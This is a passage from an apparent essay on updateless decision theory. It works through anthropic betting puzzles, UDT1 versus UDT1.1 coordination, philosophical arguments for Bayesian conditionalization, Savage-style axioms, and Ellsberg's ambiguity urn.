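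But the fault may lie in how the copy uses its posterior. On one diagnosis, it counts its evidence twice. It first takes being in a green room as evidence for heads, raising the probability to 0.9. It then treats its own answer as determining the answer of everyone in a green room, and credits itself with the whole result. Eighteen copies do this after heads and only two after tails, so the gain after heads is counted 18 times and the loss after tails twice. Weighted by the prior, these claims add up to 0.5 × 18 × 12 − 0.5 × 2 × 52 = 56. Dividing by 10, the average number of copies in green rooms, gives the updated score of 5.6.

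Yudkowsky reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested correcting this by dividing up the responsibility. Each copy in a green room counts only an eighteenth of the gain after heads, and half of the loss after tails. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2 to a copy that has updated. There are 10 such copies on average, so the total is −20, as in the original plan. The correction makes the updated choice agree with the plan again, though Yudkowsky's first reaction to it was distaste.

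An agent can therefore keep the probability of heads at one half and count the whole effect of the shared decision, or it can update to 0.9 and count only its share of the effect. If it updates and also counts the whole effect, it can lose money on bets that look reasonable. Suppose each copy in a green room can bet on heads, winning $1 if right and losing some larger sum if wrong, and the agent again cares about the total. Under the prior, each copy should risk up to $9, because 18 wins of $1 balance two losses of $9. A copy that updates and also counts the total for everyone in a green room would risk up to $81, because 0.9 × 18 × 1 balances 0.1 × 2 × 81. If the copies agreed to risk $80 each, together they would lose an average of $71 per run of the experiment.

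*Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* keeps both probabilities and assigns them to different bets. Suppose each of the 20 also gets to guess how the coin landed, winning or losing $10 personally. Someone who sees green should use 0.9 as the probability of heads and guess heads, which is worth $8 on average. The vote is different because the experimenter asks only people who see green, and there are some however the coin lands. A "Decider", meaning someone who is asked to vote, always sees green, so learns nothing from it and should keep the probability at one half. This gives the right answer in both bets, but calling the voter a Decider does little to explain why someone who is 90 percent confident of heads should vote as if the chance were 50 percent. The reason is that the payoff from the vote depends on everyone's answers, whereas the personal bet is separable, since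 each person's payoff depends only on their own guess.

The double-counting diagnosis also relies on each answer settling all the others, which may not hold when 20 separate people draw marbles. Suppose everyone else will say yes on seeing green. If one person sees green, her answer then decides whether the bet goes ahead, and saying yes is worth 5.6 to the group. If her policy were to say no, the bet would go ahead only when she drew red, and the group would average −22.8 instead of −20. She has counted her evidence once and made the best choice she can given what the others do, but the group still loses on average because everyone is doing the same.

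A commenter on the same post points out that "always say yes" and "always say no" are both locally optimal, meaning that no single person can improve the outcome by switching. The commenter then tests each policy by supposing that everyone slips one time in a hundred. If everyone means to say no, one person's yes matters only when all the other voters slip. There are 17 others after heads and one after tails, so her vote is far more likely to matter after tails, and she should say no. If everyone means to say yes, the others all do so with probability 0.84 after heads and 0.99 after tails. That difference is too small to outweigh her 0.9 probability of heads, so she should still say yes, and the group can stay at −20 when it could have had zero.

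The agents' goals also matter. *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* recommends avoiding words like "I" and "this" and describing the agent's utility in terms of particular copies, for instance by imagining that each has a number tattooed on it. Suppose a copy cares only about the money of the copy with its own number. In a green room, it gains $1 for certain if the bet goes ahead. Before it knew its room, green and red were equally likely, so the same bet was worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Double counting can't explain this disagreement, because updating has removed the red room from the calculation, just as seeing tails removes the $10,000, and dividing up responsibility doesn't restore it.

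### Two numbered copies

All the copies in green rooms see the same thing, so a single prescription covers them all. In Dai's example of the flaw in UDT1, his original theory, the copies see different things. Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

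UDT1 chooses one output at a time, so copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and neither option wins anything. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options win, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

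Neither copy has conditionalized on anything, so updating does not cause the failure. UDT1.1 avoids it by scoring whole mappings from inputs to options. The two mappings that send 1 and 2 to different options tie for the highest score, so the copies must also break the tie the same way, which they do if they run the same algorithm.

UDT1 can succeed here if M is designed for the problem. In McAllister's formal version of UDT1, M depends on a single input and output instead of a whole mapping. If M links A on input 1 to the history in which both copies win, does the same for B on input 2, and links the other two choices to the history in which they lose, then copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B. But this M already contains the coordinated solution, and the theory doesn't explain where M came from.

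Using the prior and choosing a whole policy are therefore separate ideas, and an agent can adopt either without the other. The table shows how the four combinations fare, assuming that Omega's prediction in the mugging doesn't make the agent suspect that it is a simulation:

| What the agent scores | Probabilities it uses | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single acts | Posterior | Refuses | Can miscoordinate |
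| Single acts (UDT1) | Prior | Pays | Can miscoordinate |
| Whole policies | Posterior | Refuses | Coordinates |
| Whole policies (UDT1.1) | Prior | Pays | Coordinates |

An agent that scores whole policies by its posterior can coordinate with its copy because learning its number doesn't rule out any world. Both copies exist in the same world, and each can choose the same policy. But after seeing tails in the counterfactual mugging, the same agent gives heads no weight, so the policy of refusing to pay scores highest.

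The green-room example also shows this difference if each copy can see a number on its arm. The copies then have different observations, so an agent that chooses one output at a time might be choosing only what copy 7 does on seeing green. Suppose it expects the other copies to say yes. The prior probability that copy 7 is in a green room is 0.45 with heads and 0.05 with tails, so saying yes adds 0.45 × 12 − 0.05 × 52 = +2.8 to the prior expected utility. Copy 7 therefore says yes. If the agent reasons this way for every number, the copies take a bet with an expected utility of −20 under the same prior. An agent that compares whole policies can see that it would score zero if every copy said no.

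Dai presented his fix as straightforward only when all the agents already share the same source code and preferences. When they differ, they may not all rank the same policy first. Reasoning about how agents' choices are linked had failed to coordinate even two copies of one agent, so he doubted that it would reliably produce a good and fair outcome among agents who want different things.

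## Arguments that one should plan to conditionalize

An agent that updates can expect, by its own prior, to do worse in Omega's game than one that does not. Yet philosophers who defend Bayesian updating mostly argue as an updateless agent would. They use the probabilities an agent has before it observes anything to compare the ways it could respond to each possible observation, and they recommend the response that comes out best.

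A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An updating plan assigns a set of credences to every observation the agent might make, so it is a policy whose acts are states of belief. The plan to conditionalize assigns to each observation the posterior given that observation. Pettigrew's *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (2019) examines four arguments for this plan. Two are based on the decisions a plan leads to, and the other two on how good its credences are as beliefs.

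### Better decisions

Peter M. Brown published the simplest of the four arguments in 1976. It concerns an agent who knows that it will learn which proposition in a *partition* is true. A partition is a list of propositions of which exactly one must be true. The agent will then choose the act with the highest expected utility under its new credences. Brown proved that, whatever acts are available, planning to conditionalize has at least as much expected utility under the agent's present credences as any other updating plan. For some sets of acts, it has strictly more.

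In the two-urn example, an agent that conditionalizes on drawing one red ball has a credence of 0.75 in urn A, the mostly red one. Another agent plans to overreact, moving to 0.9 for A after red and 0.9 for B after blue. If the agents only have to guess the urn, they give the same answers, so overreacting does no harm. But suppose that after a red ball someone offers a ticket that costs 0.80 and pays 1 if the urn is A. The conditionalizer turns it down and the overreactor buys it. Under the prior, a red ball has probability 0.5, and the ticket then has an expected value of 0.75, so the plan to overreact has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

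*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the proof in a few lines, using the same factoring step that splits a separable problem into branches. The proof assumes that a plan's utility in a given world is the utility, in that world, of the act the agent would choose there.

### More accurate beliefs

In *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), Greaves and Wallace seek an argument that does not depend on what an agent does with its beliefs. They start from the idea that a rational way of updating is one that the agent can expect to lead to good beliefs. They measure how good a set of credences is by its *epistemic utility*, which is usually its accuracy, or closeness to the truth.

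Write S(*c*, *w*) for the accuracy of credences *c* in world *w*, and *r*(*o*) for the credences that plan *r* prescribes after observation *o*. The accuracy of the plan in a world is the accuracy of the credences it prescribes there. We can then sort the worlds by observation and take out the probability of each branch:

EA(*r*) = Σ over *o* of P(*o*) × [ Σ over *w* in branch *o* of P(*w* given *o*) × S(*r*(*o*), *w*) ]

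Each bracket is the expected accuracy of the credences *r*(*o*), calculated using the posterior. If the posterior itself has the highest expected accuracy, the best plan is to adopt it. With a badly chosen measure of accuracy, other credences could score higher, so Greaves and Wallace's argument needs *strict propriety*, the condition that every probability function assigns itself higher expected accuracy than any alternative. The posterior is then the unique best choice in every bracket with positive probability, so conditionalizing is the unique best plan.

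Squared error satisfies the condition. For the question of which urn it is, let *x* be the agent's credence in A, and let the penalty be (1 − *x*)² if the urn is A and *x*² if it is B. If the posterior for A is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *p*. With one draw from the urn, *p* is 0.75 after red and 0.25 after blue:

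| Plan | Credence in A after red | Credence in A after blue | Prior expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Overreact | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2100 |
| Ignore the ball | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Jump to certainty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.2500 |

Jumping to certainty does no better than ignoring the ball altogether.

A different penalty can reverse this ranking. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, which is 1 − *x* if the urn is A and *x* if it is B. After a red ball, the expected penalty is 0.75(1 − *x*) + 0.25*x*, which falls as *x* rises, so the best plan is to become certain of urn A after one red ball. The accuracy argument for conditionalizing is therefore only as strong as the case for requiring strict propriety, which rules out plain distance. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* reports an argument for this requirement from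 James Joyce. For any probability function, an agent could learn that its values are the objective chances, and that function would then be the only rational one to hold. A measure of accuracy should not encourage the agent to abandon it. Alan Hájek has objected to Joyce's argument.

The theorem is also limited to plans that prescribe the same credences in any two worlds where the agent learns the same thing, just as a policy must prescribe the same act for the same observation history. This rules out a plan to believe exactly the truth in every world, which would have a penalty of zero. Greaves and Wallace exclude that plan because it requires an agent to respond to information the agent doesn't have.

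### Losses that come whatever happens

David Lewis's argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The overreactor's plan exposes it to one. Before the draw, it sells a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if the urn is A. The sale is cancelled if the ball is blue. It also bets 0.075 at even odds that the ball will be red. Both bets are fair by its prior. If the ball is red, its credence in A rises to 0.9, and it pays 0.90 for a ticket like the one it sold.

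If the ball is red, the two tickets cancel out, and the agent loses 0.15 on the difference in their prices but gains 0.075 on the even-odds bet. If the ball is blue, the agent loses its stake, so it loses 0.075 in either case. A conditionalizer would have bought the ticket back for the 0.75 it had received.

As Zendejas Medina explains in *Just as Planned* (2023), Lewis took the losses to reveal that the agent has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He thought this was the trouble, rather than the chance of meeting a clever bookmaker.

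Pettigrew and Briggs, in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), give the corresponding argument for accuracy. They assess an agent's prior and its plan as a pair. If the plan departs from conditionalization, some other pair is more accurate in every possible world. In the urn example, the agent's prior that the ball has the more common colour in its urn is 0.75. A conditionalizer stays at 0.75 after seeing the colour, because it doesn't know which urn the ball came from. The overreactor goes up to 0.9 whichever colour it sees. Its squared penalties before and after the draw add up to 0.0725 if the proposition is true and 1.3725 if it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.825 both times would have lower totals, 0.06125 and 1.36125.

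Pettigrew and Briggs wanted to show that failing to plan to conditionalize is inconsistent, not just unwise. Playing the lottery may be unwise, but it is consistent, and sometimes it pays. They also note that some decision theorists reject maximizing expected utility, and would presumably reject maximizing expected accuracy too. But hardly anyone rejects the principle that an option is bad if an alternative is certain to be better, at least where the choice doesn't influence which world is actual.

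However, Lewis's Dutch book argument assumes that a plan fixes one response to each observation. Pettigrew illustrates this gap with a meteorologist called Condi, who thinks a hurricane will hit Panama City with probability 60 percent, Pensacola with 20, Mobile with 15 and Biloxi with 5. The first two towns are in Florida, so if she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditionalizing would give them 75 and 25 percent. Suppose her plan instead permits either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, without settling which, and permits the same two splits for Mobile and Biloxi if the hurricane hit elsewhere. No Dutch book works against her, because her prior is a weighted average of the posteriors she permits. Pettigrew concludes that without the assumption, the Dutch book argument requires only that she become certain of what she learned. The argument from better decisions can still count against her plan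 if the plan's value in a world is the average over the responses it permits.

### From the plan to the belief

All four arguments assess plans from the position of an agent that has not yet observed anything. Brown averages over every branch using the prior, as do Greaves and Wallace. The arguments from Lewis and from Pettigrew and Briggs don't need an average, but they too count what happens in every branch, including those that the evidence will rule out.

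Once the ball has been drawn, it is harder to criticize the overreactor from its own point of view. Having moved to 0.9 after a red ball, it considers 0.90 a fair price for the ticket. By its new credences, staying at 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09, while moving to 0.75 has one of 0.1125. Strict propriety applies to mistaken credences as well as correct ones, so whatever probabilistic credences the agent ends up with, it will expect a lower penalty from keeping them than from switching to any others. To criticize the overreactor, we need to judge it by the prior or hold it to its plan.

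Pettigrew describes three ways to get from a claim about plans or dispositions to a claim about what an agent should actually believe. The most common one needs three premises: there is always a partition that the agent knows its evidence will come from, the agent must plan for each member, and it must carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these. Bas van Fraassen has rejected the duty to plan, and Pettigrew himself rejected the duty to follow through in a 2016 book. On the second way, if an agent ought to be disposed to conditionalize but doesn't conditionalize, then it has a disposition it ought not to have. The third requires only that an agent update as some permissible plan or disposition would have it update, whether or not the agent had such a plan or disposition.

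Pettigrew and Briggs consider a more direct argument, in which the agent keeps using its old credences to evaluate plans after learning E. It would then choose the plan to conditionalize, note that it has learned E, and adopt the posterior. They doubt that an agent must keep using its old credences this way, because those credences leave out the evidence and so are flawed. An updateless agent does keep choosing by its prior, so it needs no further argument to follow its plan, but it still faces their question of why it should rely on probabilities that omit something it knows.

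Zendejas Medina tries to justify following the plan without going back to the prior. His argument has two principles. According to the first, *irrelevance*, evidence that rules out no world in which *p* is true should leave the agent's preferences among plans for *p* unchanged. According to the second, *implementation*, an agent whose evidence entails *p* should carry out the plan for *p* that it now prefers. Learning E rules out no world in which E is true, so the agent's preferences among plans for E survive and it should act on the best of them. He imagines someone who thought yesterday that a raincoat was the better plan for rain, learns this morning that it is raining, and takes an umbrella because of this new information. It's hard to see how the fact that it is raining could be a reason to revise a plan for rain. (An agent that learns more than E may reconsider. Someone who planned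 to sell a lottery ticket for $100 needn't do so after learning that it has won.)

Zendejas Medina admits that he has no argument against a thorough sceptic about sticking to plans. Such a sceptic might point to Omega's coin. Before the toss, the agent preferred paying on tails to refusing on tails. Learning that the coin landed tails rules out no world in which it did, so irrelevance implies that the agent should pay. But the reason for accepting irrelevance was that the evidence gives no new information about what happens *if p is true*, and the agent preferred to pay because of what happens if the coin lands heads, which the evidence rules out. So the principle is well supported only where a plan for one branch has no effects in another.

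Horowitz's *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (Aristotelian Society, 2025) argues for a more radical conclusion, that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good disposition. We judge a plan by looking ahead to the situations in which we would carry it out. In those situations, the evidence E will be true, and the agent will also have learned E, adopted the prescribed credences and, if all goes well, responded rationally. A planner who takes all this into account will condition on more than E.

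Horowitz argues that dispositions lend themselves to assessment from outside. Connie and Donnie both think that if Horowitz bought a lizard, it is almost certainly green. On learning that she bought one, Connie is disposed to believe it is green, while Donnie is disposed to believe it is blue. Donnie's disposition is inaccurate by his own lights. Super-Connie, who responds to everything that will be true when she updates, would be more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz thinks we should expect people to respond only to what they have learned. This draws an attractive boundary between rationality and omniscience. It also means giving up the claim that conditionalizing is always best by the agent's own prior, which Brown, and Greaves and Wallace, set out to prove.

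### Learning E and learning that one learned E

Horowitz's first addition to the evidence, the fact that the agent learned it, comes from Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017). Greaves and Wallace assume that the propositions an agent might learn form a partition, and their proof also requires the agent to be sure that whatever it learns is true. Together these imply that the agent learns E exactly when E is true, as in the urn case, where it sees a red ball if and only if the ball is red. But an agent might think that the strongest proposition it will learn could be either P or the conjunction of P and Q. Both can be true at once, so they don't belong to a partition, and sorting worlds by which of them is true would count some worlds twice.

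The propositions "P is the strongest thing I learned" and "P and Q is the strongest thing I learned" can't both be true. Sorting worlds by what the agent learned therefore always gives a partition, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Schoenfield shows that the best plan is to conditionalize on the proposition that one learned E. This rule agrees with conditionalizing on E in Greaves and Wallace's cases but differs from it in others. She adds that if updates are rational because they maximize expected accuracy, then an agent that learns E must become certain that it learned E.

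In *Updating Without Evidence* (2022), Isaacs and Russell discuss someone who is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it is the friend, she recognizes the face and learns who it is. If it is the stranger, she can't tell, and on one natural description she learns nothing. If she conditionalizes on her evidence, her credence that it is the friend rises to 1 in the first case and stays at one half in the second. But she learns nothing only when it is the stranger, so conditionalizing on the fact that she learned nothing, as Schoenfield's rule requires, would make her certain that it is the stranger. Schoenfield's rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

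Isaacs and Russell object that she may be unable to follow this rule. Faced with the stranger, she is no better at recognizing her own uncertainty than at recognizing faces, so half the time she does what she had planned to do on seeing the friend. They therefore compare rules by what happens when she *plans* to follow them. Using squared error, we can work out the expected penalties for four rules:

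| Rule | Credence it's the friend, if it is | Credence it's the friend, if it's the stranger | Penalty if she follows the rule exactly | Penalty if she plans to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on the evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Conditionalize on having learned it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Never update | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Isaacs and Russell's best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

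The best plan is to have a credence of two thirds when it is the friend and zero when it is the stranger. Conditionalizing on a proposition about who came through the door would never produce two thirds, which is why Isaacs and Russell speak of updating without evidence. But two thirds is the probability that it is the friend given that she guesses "friend". She guesses "friend" every time it is the friend and half the time it is the stranger, so that probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25).

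In another of their cases, she looks at an unmarked clock face with 12 possible pointer positions, and her guess is equally likely to be right, one step too early or one step too late. Her evidence is that the pointer is in one of three neighbouring positions. Since that evidence is different for every position, Schoenfield's rule would require her to be certain of the pointer's exact position. The best plan for someone with this eyesight is to spread her credence equally over the three positions, which is ordinary conditionalization on the evidence. Which rule is better therefore depends on the mistakes the agent expects to make, and the fact that evidence does not reveal itself doesn't by itself favour either rule.

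Zendejas Medina defends conditionalizing on E in a different way. In his example, a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. She does have it, but she can't see the other hands and has good reason to think hers is worse. Nobody would say she must raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan holds. Similarly, he argues, someone who has learned E without learning that she learned it is bound by her plan for E, not by her plan for having learned E. He thinks Schoenfield answered a different question, about how best to respond to the fact that one has learned E rather than to E itself.

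Schoenfield's way of sorting worlds is the natural one for an updateless agent, because a branch contains only the worlds in which the agent makes a given observation, not every world in which what it observed is true. If the woman in the café were one of McAllister's algorithms, we would have to decide whether her input was the face or her guess about it, and that decision would determine her best policy.

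### When a belief in one branch changes another

In Brown's proof and in Greaves and Wallace's, the score in each branch depends only on the agent's credences in that branch. This is separability again, applied to credences instead of acts, and the theorems fail without it.

Omega's coin is a counterexample to Brown's conclusion. After seeing tails, an agent will pay if it keeps its credence in heads at one half and counts what its willingness to pay would earn on heads, whereas an agent that conditionalizes will refuse. Relative to the prior, a plan not to update on the coin toss therefore has higher expected utility than a plan to conditionalize. Brown's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would choose on tails.

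We can build a similar example about accuracy. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and asks for its credence that the ball in a closed box is red. After heads, the ball comes from urn A, so it is red with probability 0.75. After tails, a perfect predictor fills the box. If the agent would have been certain of red after heads, the predictor puts in a red ball. Otherwise, it tosses another fair coin to choose between red and blue.

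| Plan | Credence in red after heads | Credence in red after tails | Expected penalty after heads | Expected penalty after tails | Prior expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Be certain of red | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

The second plan is the best available. After heads, it prescribes certainty that the ball is red, even though the ball has a one-in-four chance of being blue. The probability of red after heads is 0.75 under every plan, so this plan cannot be described as conditionalizing on the coin. An agent that has seen heads and scores its options by the posterior would choose 0.75, which lowers its expected loss in that branch by 0.0625. But certainty lowers the expected loss after tails by 0.25, and the prior favors this larger reduction because the two branches are equally likely. Omega's $100 and $10,000 compare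 in the same way.

Hilary Greaves later devised cases in which an agent's beliefs influence the facts. Joyce and Weatherson single out one of them as a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses. In this case, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she has zero credence that there is a child in front of her, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. Measured by squared error, believing what she sees gives her an inaccuracy of 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. Denying it gives her an inaccuracy of 1 for the first child but lets her be right about the other ten. Most people think it would be irrational for her to deny what she sees in order to be more accurate overall.

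Horowitz gives a milder example in which she buys a red salamander if the reader believes it will be red and a spotted one if the reader believes it will be spotted. Someone who has learned only that the pet is a salamander could be certain that it will be red and be right, but a credence of one half in red seems the reasonable response.

In both of these examples, the agent's credence affects facts in the branch it is actually in. Emily has already seen the child, and updating on that doesn't remove the temptation, so her case is a problem for any agent that aims at total accuracy. In the case of the coin and the box, the benefit is entirely in the other branch, so an agent that updates on heads no longer has any reason to be certain of red. That case therefore distinguishes updateless agents from updateful ones.

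The trade in the box case looks attractive because it maximizes expected accuracy under the prior, the standard Greaves and Wallace use to recommend conditionalizing. A defender of conditionalization can say that such trades are never a good reason to believe anything, but must then either limit that standard to cases where credences don't affect the facts or find another reason to conditionalize.

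An updateless agent does not always face this difficulty when it acts against its posterior. Omega predicts whether the agent will pay, not what it believes, so the agent can be certain that the coin landed tails and still hand over the $100.

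## The assumptions that turn a best plan into Bayesian updating

The arguments from better decisions and more accurate beliefs start with an agent that already has probabilities. Economists can derive Bayesian updating without that assumption. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage assumed only that an agent has preferences, and listed conditions under which it must choose as if it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) added the agent's preferences after an observation. He proved that if these preferences satisfy dynamic consistency and consequentialism, along with conditions like Savage's, the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. An updateless agent does not always choose as a Bayesian would, so it must violate at least one of these conditions.

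### The axioms

In Savage's framework, an *act* is a list of outcomes, one for each possible world, so a whole policy counts as one act. The notation *f* ≽ *g* means that the agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* before it observes anything, and *f* ≻ *g* means that it likes *f* more. Adding "given E" means that the agent has these preferences after learning that event E has occurred, where E is an event it did not consider impossible. The act (*f*, *h*) has the outcomes of *f* inside E and the outcomes of *h* outside it. A single outcome *x* also stands for the act that yields *x* in every world.

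| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive | *f* ≽ *g* or *g* ≽ *f*; if *f* ≽ *g* and *g* ≽ *h*, then *f* ≽ *h*; the same given E |
| Dynamic consistency | Learning E does not change the ranking of two acts that have the same outcomes outside E | If *f* = *g* outside E, then *f* ≽ *g* exactly when *f* ≽ *g* given E |
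| Consequentialism | After learning E, the agent ignores outcomes outside E | If *f* = *f′* and *g* = *g′* inside E, then *f* ≽ *g* given E exactly when *f′* ≽ *g′* given E |
| Stable tastes | The ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the event in which they occur | (*x*, *h*) ≽ (*y*, *h*) exactly when *x* ≽ *y* |
| Stable bets | Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | If *x* ≻ *y* and *x′* ≻ *y′*, then [*x* on A, else *y*] ≽ [*x* on B, else *y*] exactly when [*x′* on A, else *y′*] ≽ [*x′* on B, else *y′*] |
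| Something at stake | The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes | *x* ≻ *y* for some *x* and *y* |
| Fine divisions | The worlds divide into pieces so small that changing the outcome in one piece never reverses a strict preference | If *f* ≻ *g*, then for any *x* there is a finite partition such that, for each piece C, [*x* on C, else *f*] ≻ *g* and *f* ≻ [*x* on C, else *g*] |

The last four assumptions are standard ones from Savage, and an updateless agent can accept them all. The dispute is about the assumptions in the second and third rows.

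Together, those two rows imply the *sure-thing principle*, the best known of Savage's own conditions. Under this principle, the agent's preference between two acts doesn't depend on what they have in common. Suppose (*f*, *h*) ≽ (*g*, *h*). Both acts have the outcomes of *h* outside E, so by dynamic consistency the agent has the same preference given E. Replacing *h* with another act *k* changes nothing inside E, so by consequentialism (*f*, *k*) ≽ (*g*, *k*) given E. These two acts also agree outside E, so dynamic consistency, applied in the other direction, gives (*f*, *k*) ≽ (*g*, *k*).

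Given that principle and the other axioms, Savage's theorem gives a prior P and a utility function U such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility (at least when each act has finitely many possible outcomes). The agent's earlier preferences then determine its preferences after the observation, because *f* ≽ *g* given E exactly when (*f*, *h*) ≽ (*g*, *h*). Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), calls this Savage's rule. He notes that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to the rule plus the sure-thing principle. He also notes that dynamic consistency and consequentialism are the basis of backward induction, in which an agent solves the last part of a problem without considering the rest.

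### Acts that differ outside the observed event

To see why Savage's rule amounts to Bayesian updating, compare the prior expected utilities of two acts world by world:

EU(*f*) − EU(*g*) = Σ over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × [U(*f* in *w*) − U(*g* in *w*)]

If the acts agree outside E, every term outside E is zero. Inside E, P(E) comes out as a common factor, as P(*o*) did when we split the sum by branch:

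EU(*f*) − EU(*g*) = P(E) × [EU(*f* given E) − EU(*g* given E)]

Because P(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the act that is better by the prior is also better by the posterior. For the walker, heeding the forecast and always taking the umbrella have the same outcomes when the forecast is for rain. Their prior expected utilities are 7.6 and 7.2, a difference of 0.4. Given a dry forecast, their expected utilities are 8.33 and 7.67, and multiplying that difference by 0.6, the probability of a dry forecast, also gives 0.4.

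With Omega's coin, the agent observes tails and does nothing on heads under either policy, so the two policies might seem to agree outside the observed event. But Savage's acts are lists of outcomes, and on heads a policy of paying yields $10,000 while a policy of refusing yields nothing. The sum keeps its second term:

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

The axiom of dynamic consistency covers only acts that agree outside E, so it doesn't apply to this pair. An updateful agent can refuse to pay Omega without violating anything in the table. But it gives up the broader idea that the axiom is meant to capture, which Siniscalchi describes as being willing, at every point, to carry out the plan the agent judged best beforehand. In an ordinary problem, there is no difference between the axiom and this broader idea, because by the time the agent chooses, its choice can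 no longer affect what happens outside E.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates a good reason for the restriction with the example of someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. After learning which event occurred, she would rather have put all her money on it, and it would be absurd to require her to keep preferring the original division. But she can only wish she had bet differently, whereas the agent facing Omega still has to choose between two policies that differ on heads.

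An updateless agent ranks policies after tails just as it did before the toss, so it keeps to the plan in the broad sense and must violate consequentialism. A third act shows the violation. In this act, the agent loses $100 on tails and Omega would have paid nothing on heads. The third act has the same outcome on tails as paying Omega, but the updateless agent prefers paying Omega to refusing, and refusing to the third act.

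Dai's 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* draws on Ghirardato's theorem. An agent that accepts the two axioms and the other assumptions in the table has to update by Bayes' rule. But if it wants to carry out its best plan even when that plan has effects in other branches, it has to give up consequentialism, and then the derivation of Bayes' rule fails.

The theorem doesn't apply to the hitchhiker in the desert. Savage's events have to be the same whatever the agent chooses, so we would describe the worlds by whether the driver judges correctly. A traveller who would pay gets to town if the driver judges correctly, and one who would refuse gets there only if the driver is mistaken. The worlds in which "I am in town" is true therefore depend on the policy, so there is no single event E outside which the two policies could agree or disagree.

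### Ellsberg's urn

An agent may have to choose between its plan and consequentialism even when nobody is predicting anything. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent can bet on its colour for a prize of 10. (The economists quoted below vary the colours and sometimes the size of the urn, but keep the proportions.)

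| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| On black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Many people prefer red to black in the first pair of bets and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in the second. No single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. But the preferences make sense for someone who dislikes *ambiguity*, or not knowing the odds, because both preferred bets have known odds. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler modelled such a person as having a set of priors and scoring each act by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. The last column gives these scores for a set with one prior for each possible number of black balls from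 0 to 60.

These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in what a yellow ball pays. They lead to a conflict over updating if the agent learns something before it bets. Suppose someone draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the game ends. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black. In game A a yellow ball pays 0, and in game B it pays 10. Before the draw, the agent's best plan is to bet on red in game A and on black in game B. If it hears that the ball is not yellow, the two games are identical from then on, so an agent that obeys consequentialism must make the same bet in both and abandon one of its plans.

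If the agent updates every prior in its set by Bayes' rule, it abandons the plan for game B. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth 3.33 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent bets on red.

Each game's payoffs are separable, since what the agent does when the ball isn't yellow doesn't affect what a yellow ball pays. But the scoring prevents the agent from splitting its calculation by branch, as an expected utility maximizer can, because the lowest value of a sum need not equal the sum of the lowest values in each branch. In game B, the payment for yellow protects a bet on black, because an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. An agent that looks only at the branch where the ball isn't yellow misses this protection.

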